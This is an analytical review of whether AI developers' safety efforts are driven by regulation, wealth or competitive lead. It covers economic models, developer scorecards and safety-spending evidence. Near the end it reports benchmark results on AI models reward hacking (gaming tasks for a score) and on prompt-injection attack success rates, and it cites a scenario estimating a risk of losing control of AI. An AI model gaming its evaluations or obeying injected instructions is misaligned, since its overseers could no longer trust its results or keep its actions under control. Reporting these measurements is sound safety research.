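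Liability rules can also change behaviour without changing anyone's wealth. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a firm that takes the required care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive leads some firms to take full care even though their assets are smaller than the harm. In the example, a developer with assets of 8 would spend 2.1 under strict liability and 3.0 under a negligence rule.

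Shavell assumed that care takes effort and doesn't reduce the money available for damages. AI safety costs money, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) analyze that case in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. A dollar spent on care is a dollar that victims can't collect later, so for a firm that might lose everything, that dollar of care effectively costs slightly less than a dollar. Building on work by Beard, they find that such a firm may even spend more on care than is efficient, and that its spending drops back once it can pay damages in full. Safety therefore need not rise steadily with wealth. The excess is tiny in the example, where a developer with assets just under 23 spends 3.04 instead of the efficient 3.0.

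Even the richest developers may be judgment-proof in a catastrophe, meaning that they couldn't pay for all the harm they caused. In this model, developers spend more on safety as their assets grow. But if an accident could do 1,000 of harm, a company with assets of 20 would spend only 3.0 on safety, when the best amount for society would be 6.9.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this literature to frontier AI. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists several other reasons why firms take the wrong amount of care, including competition, financial distress and the hope of a government bailout. A bailout would limit D, so if governments are more likely to rescue large developers, the largest ones might not be the most careful.

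Trout favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer. In Shavell's model, this works if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, because they charge careless firms more and firms then take full care. If insurers can't observe this, insured firms take no care at all. Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, which works even on firms with few assets but depends on the regulator's ability to write good rules. Regulation doesn't make firms pay for the harm they do while obeying the rules, so too many may still enter a dangerous business. A later version of the model describes individuals, and Shavell (2005) cautions that many but not all of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

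### Races, where a lead buys caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

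The model also has a number for enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

lead over the second team ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. It would then have at most a 30% chance of a success worth 1 to it. If it stays behind, it has a 60% chance of seeing the leader succeed, which is worth 0.5 to it, so its expected payoff is also 0.3. It has no reason to cut corners. But if the leader raised its safety any further, the second team would do better by racing.

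Wealth helps in this model only if it increases the lead. When every team's capability rises by the same amount, the leader is no more careful than before. This result is the clearest formal support for the idea that a developer needs to be ahead to be safe, but it depends on teams knowing each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it can't respond to its lead, and its safety rises with its own capability instead. Real developers probably know only part of what their rivals can do, since developers publish test results for released models and keep other results secret.

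Information about capabilities also increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. At low enmity, however, public information can be safer than private. A law that made developers disclose their progress could therefore lower or raise the risk.

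The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include a regulator, but one is easy to add. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, a law that forbids any safety level below 0.5 stops the second team from dropping to 0.3. The leader can then raise its own safety from 0.6 to 0.8 and still win. The law makes the leader safer even though the leader already exceeded the minimum, which can't happen in a model with a single developer.

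The effect spills over to the leader, so both teams' safety rises by 0.2, and a difference-in-differences study that used the leader as an unaffected control would find no effect.

The race has only one winner and one decision. Real developers release models repeatedly, and one that comes second can still earn billions.

### Rules for developers and for the firms that use their models

Companies often build products on a frontier developer's model, so lawmakers must decide which of them to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a two-stage game. First, a "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. Then a "specialist" adapts the model for a particular use, such as health care, and can improve both further. The two share the revenue. A regulator can set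 a minimum safety level for the generalist's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

In the simplest numerical example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which two firms split equally. Adding safety costs a firm the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to reach 0.4, below its current safety of 0.5, and sets no requirement for the generalist. The generalist stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless. It receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, without spending anything on safety, whereas before it made a profit of 0.19 on safety. The specialist has to add the whole 0.4 itself. It makes less money but stays in business, and it has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In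 this example, any minimum between about 0.38 and 0.5 makes the product less safe.

A stronger law that covers both firms can double safety. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, each firm adds 0.5, and each firm's profit from safety rises from 0.19 to 0.25. They wouldn't do this without a law, because each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the revenue, so it would rather leave the work to the other. The law works as a commitment device, holding both firms to a bargain that neither could trust the other to keep.

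Performance doesn't change in this example because the costs of safety and performance are independent. It would rise if safety work made it cheaper to improve, and could fall if safety work made it more expensive.

Laufer and colleagues model a generalist that develops an AI model and a specialist that adapts it. They prove that, in every version of their quadratic-cost game where the firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak safety rule on the specialist makes the product less safe. In their simulations, this still happened when the firms could negotiate their revenue shares. Regulating only the generalist never reduces safety in the game. That is reassuring about the frontier laws in California and New York, which place duties on model developers, but the proofs cover only one generalist and one specialist, with no competitors. They also assume that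 the two firms' safety work adds up, whereas adapting a model can in practice undo some of its safeguards.

### Where extra safety computing should come from

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a regulator has already decided to make a developer do more safety research. The developer must take the computing power for this either from its customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. The regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting the services customers lose and the delay in progress.

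In the baseline, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research, and 45% for customers. It takes 18 months to build an AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI on the way. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan stresses that the results describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risks.

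Moving compute from customers to safety work reduces customers' services now but doesn't delay new models. Moving it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also leaves the world exposed to each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. On balance, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

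Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the research compute when the race to the endpoint is over. If customers can use all of it, their share of compute rises to 95%, so each month of delay deprives them of a lot of service. It is then better to take safety compute from customers, which removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, than from capability research, which removes 0.062. If customers can't use any of the freed compute, they lose little service from delay, and capability research becomes the better source, removing 0.111 units of danger per unit of lost service. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

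The answer depends on how compute is divided at the start. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, the developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, even if customers could use everything research frees. The answer also depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose. The more they lose, the less compute they have left, and the more losing another unit hurts them.

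With the baseline shares, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the risk falls to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

The developer in Gan's model has no goals of its own and simply obeys, so the model can't predict how much safety work a company would do without a law. The model also assumes that the speed of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount, so a developer that doubled its compute and still gave 5% of it to safety would learn about safety no faster. This assumption is partly why rules look useful in the model and growth does not.

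### Patterns that would tell the explanations apart

Cases where the suspected causes don't occur together are the most informative. If a developer becomes safer in a year when its revenue and its lead both grow, that fits both the resources explanation and the race model, but the safety of a rich developer that falls behind can fit only one of them. The table lists the patterns we would expect if one cause mattered most.

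| Main cause of safety | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Developers below a new legal minimum rise to it, and those already above it change little | Regulated developers improve no more than equally rich unregulated ones with no sign of spillover |
| Resources, because rich developers have more to lose | Safety spending rises with assets, but more slowly than assets do; tougher liability raises it at the same level of wealth | Developers with far more to lose spend no more on safety |
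| Resources, because poor developers can't afford safety | New money raises safety at developers that were short of cash and not at others | Developers that were short of cash spend new money on everything except safety |
| Lead over rivals | Caution grows with the lead and shrinks when a rival catches up, even if revenue stays the same | A developer that loses its lead keeps all its precautions |
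| Interaction | A law achieves more where developers can afford to comply, or the leader becomes safer once its rivals must meet a minimum | Rules, money and leads have the same effects together as they do separately |

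## Scorecards that compare AI developers

The quickest way to look for these patterns is to compare developers' safety practices with their wealth. Several research groups have already graded developers on safety practice. Their scorecards can help show whether richer developers score higher, but not why.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans), governance, and information sharing.

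FLI's staff collected company documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. The index's seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain. Each letter grade converts to a number, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades in that domain, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

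| Company | Overall score | Parent's revenue in 2025 | Own revenue from AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | $1–100 billion | $1–100 billion |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | $1–100 billion | $1–100 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Above $100 billion | Not published |
| Meta | 1.32 | Above $100 billion | Not published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Below $1 billion | Below $1 billion |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Above $100 billion | Not published |
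| xAI | 0.65 | $1–100 billion | Below $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Probably below $1 billion | Probably below $1 billion |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Below $1 billion | Below $1 billion |

Anthropic has the highest score, but it is only a C+, and the bottom three companies fail. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Does the ranking follow money?

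A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It needs only the order of the companies, which helps here because nobody has comparable revenue figures for all nine. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, and Google and Meta don't report what their AI models earn. The table therefore uses broad revenue groups, and companies in the same group share a rank: 2 for the three largest, 5 for the middle three and 8 for the three smallest.

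The parent company's revenue, used as the measure of resources, has a correlation of 0.47 with the safety score. The small companies do worst, with an average rank of 7.3 out of nine. But the middle group averages 3.3 and the giants 4.3, so beyond a certain size more money doesn't seem to bring a better score. The correlation is also weak evidence, because one at least this high would turn up about 11% of the time if safety and revenue were unrelated.

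Exact figures would rank the companies within each group. In one group, Google's parent Alphabet earns more than Meta, which earns more than Alibaba. The correlation would be between 0.33 and 0.67, depending on the order within the other two groups.

The correlation is stronger when the measure is the AI unit's own revenue, although Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba are then excluded for lack of figures. Of the six companies left, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned more than $1 billion from AI, and they also have the two highest scores. The correlation rises to 0.83, the highest possible when companies are split at $1 billion. Those two would have the top scores by chance about 7% of the time (one case in 15).

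Most of that rise comes from dropping the three giants, not from a better measure of resources. For the same six companies, the parents' revenue already gives a correlation of 0.68. The rest of the rise comes from xAI, which moves from the middle group to the small one when the revenue of its parent, SpaceX, is no longer counted. That move is debatable because xAI owns the social network X. Including X's advertising sales would put xAI back in the middle group with OpenAI and Anthropic and return the correlation to 0.68.

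Neither measure is clearly right. If rich developers are careful because they have more to lose, the parent's wealth matters, since an accident hurts the parent's share price and reputation. But if poor developers are careless because they can't pay for tests, the budget the parent gives its AI unit matters, and revenue is a poor guide to that budget.

### Mistral and xAI

These figures depend heavily on Mistral, a small company that ranks last, as the resources explanation predicts. Without it, the correlation with the parent company's revenue falls from 0.47 to 0.29.

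Lack of money doesn't explain everything Mistral has left undone, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists it among six companies that promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit and didn't publish one. A weak framework costs little to write, and the start-ups Magic and Cohere both published frameworks. FLI's reviewers offer a different explanation, that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI.

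Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and it argues that customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company can hardly do that once customers have downloaded the model. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

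xAI's failing grade is harder to explain by resources, because its parent, SpaceX, is rich. Regulation doesn't explain the grade well either, because SpaceX's revenue almost certainly brings xAI under the fullest duties of California's SB 53. Unlike Mistral, xAI has published a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised in the framework. An earlier draft also set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

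The leaders' attitude to risk could explain both companies' scores, and controlling for revenue would not remove this confounder. But two companies are too few to show that it is the main cause.

### Promises to the White House

Another study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers more companies, including several of the richest in the world. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The study examined what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

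The scorecard divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every case and agreed on 76% of the cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

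A company's wealth does not predict these scores well. Six of the signatories (Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) were each worth more than a trillion dollars at the end of 2024. They average 58%, compared with about 50% for the other ten. The size of this gap depends heavily on Apple, because the other five trillion-dollar companies average 67%.

Apple was at a disadvantage because it had five months between signing and scoring, while the others had at least 15. It also makes image models, so it had to earn the four points for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, which companies without such models got automatically. But even with those four points, it would have scored only 27% and still come last.

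Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, predicts scores better. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Early signers also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

These two patterns are almost the same, because six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than several companies that signed later. The scoring also slightly favors Forum members, because Wang and colleagues gave one point for sharing information about risks largely on the basis of Forum membership. That point is worth about three percentage points of a gap of more than 30.

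Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' scores reflect business practices that suited the commitments better, rather than an effect of the commitments. The study has no scores from before 2023 and no companies that refused to sign, so it can't support a difference-in-differences estimate. It also can't separate the effect of Forum membership from that of being at the frontier, because the members include the companies with the most capable models.

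### Safety frameworks on paper

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, grades companies only on their published safety frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

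Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, the South Korean company Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%.

The wealthiest of these companies got middling scores on this measure. Five were worth more than a trillion dollars at the end of 2025 or belonged to a parent that was, and they scored between 16% and 21%, with an average of 19%. The other seven also averaged 19%, but their scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

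Some of the missing provisions are cheap. One criterion is whether a company has a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, but the median company scored zero. A company the size of Google or Amazon can afford another executive, so lack of money can't explain its low score. A rule requiring the appointment could plausibly have an effect on these companies.

Google DeepMind ranks below Meta in Stelling and colleagues' assessment but well above it in FLI's index. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit promises, since Google's framework uses more discretionary language and other assessments also give credit for research. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted research papers and reports on individual models. It later stopped counting them, partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish, which could favour the larger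 ones. A scorecard that counts publications can therefore give richer companies higher safety scores even if they are no more careful.

A company's practice can also differ from its written promises. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which included a requirement to pause training that the company later dropped. SaferAI doesn't rate companies without a framework, so Mistral and DeepSeek receive no score instead of a zero.

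### Who discloses the most

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run an annual scorecard that measures only what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the data and computing power behind a model, its tests, and how people use it after release. It was still the current edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

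The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, joined IBM in the top group, which averaged 78. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

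Neither regulation nor resources explains why IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs rank at the top. All three sell mainly to other companies. A bank that wants to build on a model has reasons to ask where the model's training data came from, and a supplier that answers may win the contract. If so, the type of customer affects disclosure separately from revenue, and an analyst who controlled only for revenue would miss this effect.

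Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. The Code was only a few months old at the time, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign it. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that put in more effort, by writing their own transparency reports and engaging more with the researchers, scored considerably higher.

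The scorecards rank some companies differently. IBM came first for transparency but scored only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI, which came first on those commitments, was in the middle group for transparency. A correlation between wealth and "safety" therefore depends as much on which scorecard is used as on how wealth is measured.

### Who answers the survey

All these scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. FLI acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Secrecy about security can be sensible, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help an attacker.

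Five companies answered FLI's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They are also the top five in the ranking. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. This pattern is much stronger than any of the correlations with revenue.

Careful companies may answer FLI's survey more often because they have more to report. But answering can also raise a company's grade directly, since it gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and FLI counts participation as one of its 37 indicators. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, a much richer company that did not answer.

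### When the score already contains the rules

Testing whether regulation improves safety requires measuring the two separately, but FLI's index mixes them. Of the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain, three record whether a company reported under the G7's voluntary scheme, signed the EU's Code of Practice, and adhered to the Seoul commitments. A fourth covers the company's stance on AI safety laws.

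If the reviewers weighted the ten equally, these four would make up 40% of one domain and about 7% of the overall score, or at most 0.29 points. That is twice the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral, but much smaller than the 2.33-point gap between Mistral and Anthropic. Companies without a safety framework also got some credit in another domain for signing relevant commitments. A company can thus raise its score by signing a code, and the increase would appear in a regression as an effect of the code on safety even if nothing else at the company had changed.

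The law also influences the reviewers' expectations. FLI gave them a summary of the relevant parts of the EU's Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as a reference point, and told them to use their own judgement. A separate summary explained Chinese rules, so that the reviewers wouldn't mistake a lack of voluntary pledges in China for a lack of care. These summaries make the grades fairer across countries but less independent of regulation.

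### One impression, six grades

FLI's reviewers know which company they are grading, and many grade it in several domains. Their grades may therefore be subject to what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgements about separate qualities. For example, a reviewer who admires Anthropic's research may also grade its governance generously.

If all seven reviewers graded every domain and one of them marked a company down by a full grade throughout, its overall score would fall by a seventh of a point, or 0.14, which is the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. Fewer than seven people grade some domains, so one person's impression can count for more. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests, which is a small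 sign that reviewers do respond to the evidence.

The panel as a whole may also be biased. Axios noted that several members are known for their concern about advanced AI. Some grades reflect views about what companies should do. For example, FLI counts military work under current harms, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the panel's assessment isn't evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

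### Safetywashing

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on a company's publications or a reviewer's opinion of it. But they can measure general capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on standard tests, and checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. On many safety tests, more capable models tended to score higher, so a model's safety results could improve simply because it was more capable. Tests of social bias were among those that followed capability less closely. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

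A rich developer can buy more computing power and train a more capable model. If that model then does better on a safety test, the developer's score rises without any extra safety work, and a regression of safety scores on resources will overstate the effect of resources on safety practice.

Two years later, FLI still uses four sets of safety benchmarks in its index, but it calls the results a minimum rather than a full picture. Its reviewers said that passing them shows only "basic functionality". One reviewer repeated the charge of safetywashing against companies that market their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal.

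Newer tests measure how models behave when they act on their own. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported its first results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

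Google did far better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the best result of any model tested. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia, another of the world's richest companies. Google's two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Flash is its cheaper line of models and Argon is its flagship. But the same company's money was behind both, so it can't explain why Flash was among the worst on the other test and Argon was the best on this one.

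## Whether safety spending and governance move together

Scorecards mostly grade what companies publish. A more direct test of the resources explanation would track how much developers spend on safety as they grow richer, but there is no known audited figure for safety spending at any frontier developer. The most likely place for one was the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balancing its shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. But the main costs in its accounts are serving customers, research and development (R&D), and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Safety research would normally fall under R&D, together with work on making models more capable.

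That leaves a few partial measures, and each counts something different.

### Compute, people and papers

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the company spent around $360 million on safety compute in six months, not counting salaries. The true figure could be quite different, because one week in July may not be typical and Tom's Hardware's category may be wider than Anthropic's.

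OpenAI has reportedly moved 5–10% of its compute to safety work. Outsiders can't tell from this figure how much compute safety work had before. OpenAI gave another figure in a blog post on 18 August. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system that monitors the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5% to the company's total compute use. OpenAI said it would not pass the added cost on to customers.

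Estimates of headcount are even rougher. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", though she called this a rough estimate. Any such count depends on who qualifies as safety staff. It may or may not include an engineer who stops hackers from stealing a model, or a lawyer who writes the rules for its use.

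The last measure is a count of publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind has listed since 2023. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The paper rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a smooth trend for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic.

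This result was surprising given Anthropic's reputation, but it's weak evidence about effort. OpenAI published about six posts a year on average, so reclassifying one of them changes a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. A title is also a poor guide to a paper's content. The count's author suggests that Anthropic's safety work may have held steady while its product teams, such as the one behind Claude Code, started to publish more. The author also warns that the work behind a blog post differs between companies, and that OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for publishing one.

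We can't add these measures together because they overlap. A project that uses a researcher's time and a block of compute and then produces a blog post would count once in each. We can't rank the companies either. Anthropic's 6% is safety's share of its R&D compute, while the 5–10% that OpenAI reportedly moved is a change rather than a level. R&D takes roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, so safety's share of the company's total compute would be closer to 4%.

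Some of the largest sacrifices developers make for safety are of time, revenue or commercial lead rather than spending. OpenAI lost time when it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, but its compute bill would have fallen if anything. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The measures above would not capture such sacrifices, and outsiders can't easily check how large they were.

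### A larger total and a smaller share

Even complete, accurate data on safety spending could support opposite conclusions about whether a developer became more careful as it grew, depending on whether an analyst compares total safety spending or its share of R&D. For example, a hypothetical developer might spend $1 billion on R&D, including $100 million on safety, and two years later spend $5 billion, including $300 million on safety. Its safety spending would have tripled, but safety's share of R&D would have fallen from 10% to 6%.

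Whether a developer's total safety spending matters more than its safety spending relative to its size depends on what makes AI dangerous. Some safety problems need solving only once, and for these problems total spending matters most. For example, a reliable way to detect that a model is lying would be just as useful at a developer with a large capabilities budget as at one with a small budget. Other safety work grows with the company, because the developer has to test every new model and watch every new group of agents. If total safety spending grows more slowly than that work, the developer can fall behind even while spending more each year.

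A falling safety share is consistent with the resources explanation. In the simple model of a developer with more to lose, safety spending rises with wealth but more slowly, so its share falls. The invented developer fits this pattern, since its safety spending grows by about 0.7% for each 1% of growth in R&D. The falling share would be evidence against the stronger claim that richer developers give safety a higher priority.

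Anthropic has grown by about as much as the invented company, in half the time. According to Tom's Hardware, it spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the same period a year later. Safety compute therefore had to grow almost fivefold in a year to keep its share, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

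Growth also makes safety compute cost more in lost sales. In the first half of 2025, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $1.14 of revenue. A year later it brought in $6.84. The company says it has too little compute to meet customer demand, so moving a chip from customers to safety research now costs it far more revenue than before. The income effect (a richer company can afford more safety) and the substitution effect (each unit of safety costs it more) therefore work against each other, and the income effect may not be larger.

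Lack of cash no longer limits Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the share sale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that compute costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. The resources explanation, if it means that developers are careless because they can't pay for safety, may still apply to a small start-up, but it can't explain much about Anthropic in late 2026.

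It doesn't seem to describe OpenAI either, at least according to David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports and then resigned in protest. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson said that alignment is held back because "we don't know how" to do it, not because resources or effort are lacking. But he also wrote in his resignation essay that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI could surely afford to hire such people, so if Robinson's impression is accurate, the company lacked them because it didn't consider them important enough.

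### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the following four years.

OpenAI promised its safety team a fixed amount of compute, 20% of its 2023 stock, although many people remember the promise as a continuing share of the company's total. If that total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The promise also didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year.

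The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come from unhappy or anonymous insiders, and OpenAI has no public record of its compute use to check them against. But Leike complained under his own name, and his account agrees with what the anonymous sources told Fortune.

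OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly throughout this period, so the episode counts against the idea that companies automatically spend more on safety as they earn more. It also shows that a voluntary spending pledge provides little assurance when nobody outside the company can measure the spending. Outsiders can't verify the 2026 figures either.

### Do well-governed companies do more safety work?

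Governance means the internal rules and bodies that decide on risk, such as a board's powers or a channel for whistleblowers. If governance makes companies put more effort into safety, companies with stronger governance should also put in more effort. There is no spending data to test this, but the Future of Life Institute grades governance and "existential safety" separately in its index. The existential-safety grade is the closest thing in the index to a measure of research effort. It covers a company's strategy for highly advanced AI, how it monitors and controls its own models, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

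| Company | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.47 between a company's overall score and its parent's revenue. The only three companies that avoided an F for existential safety also have the three best governance grades, which would happen by chance one time in 84.

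The same panel graded both columns, so a halo effect could produce this agreement. Governance has a correlation of 0.87 with existential safety, and its correlations with the other four domains range from 0.83 (current harms) to 0.93 (information sharing). If better governance had a special effect on safety research, we would expect its correlation with existential safety to be unusually high. The pattern looks more like one underlying factor that influences all the grades, which could be the reviewers' impressions, the companies' openness or their leaders' attitude to risk.

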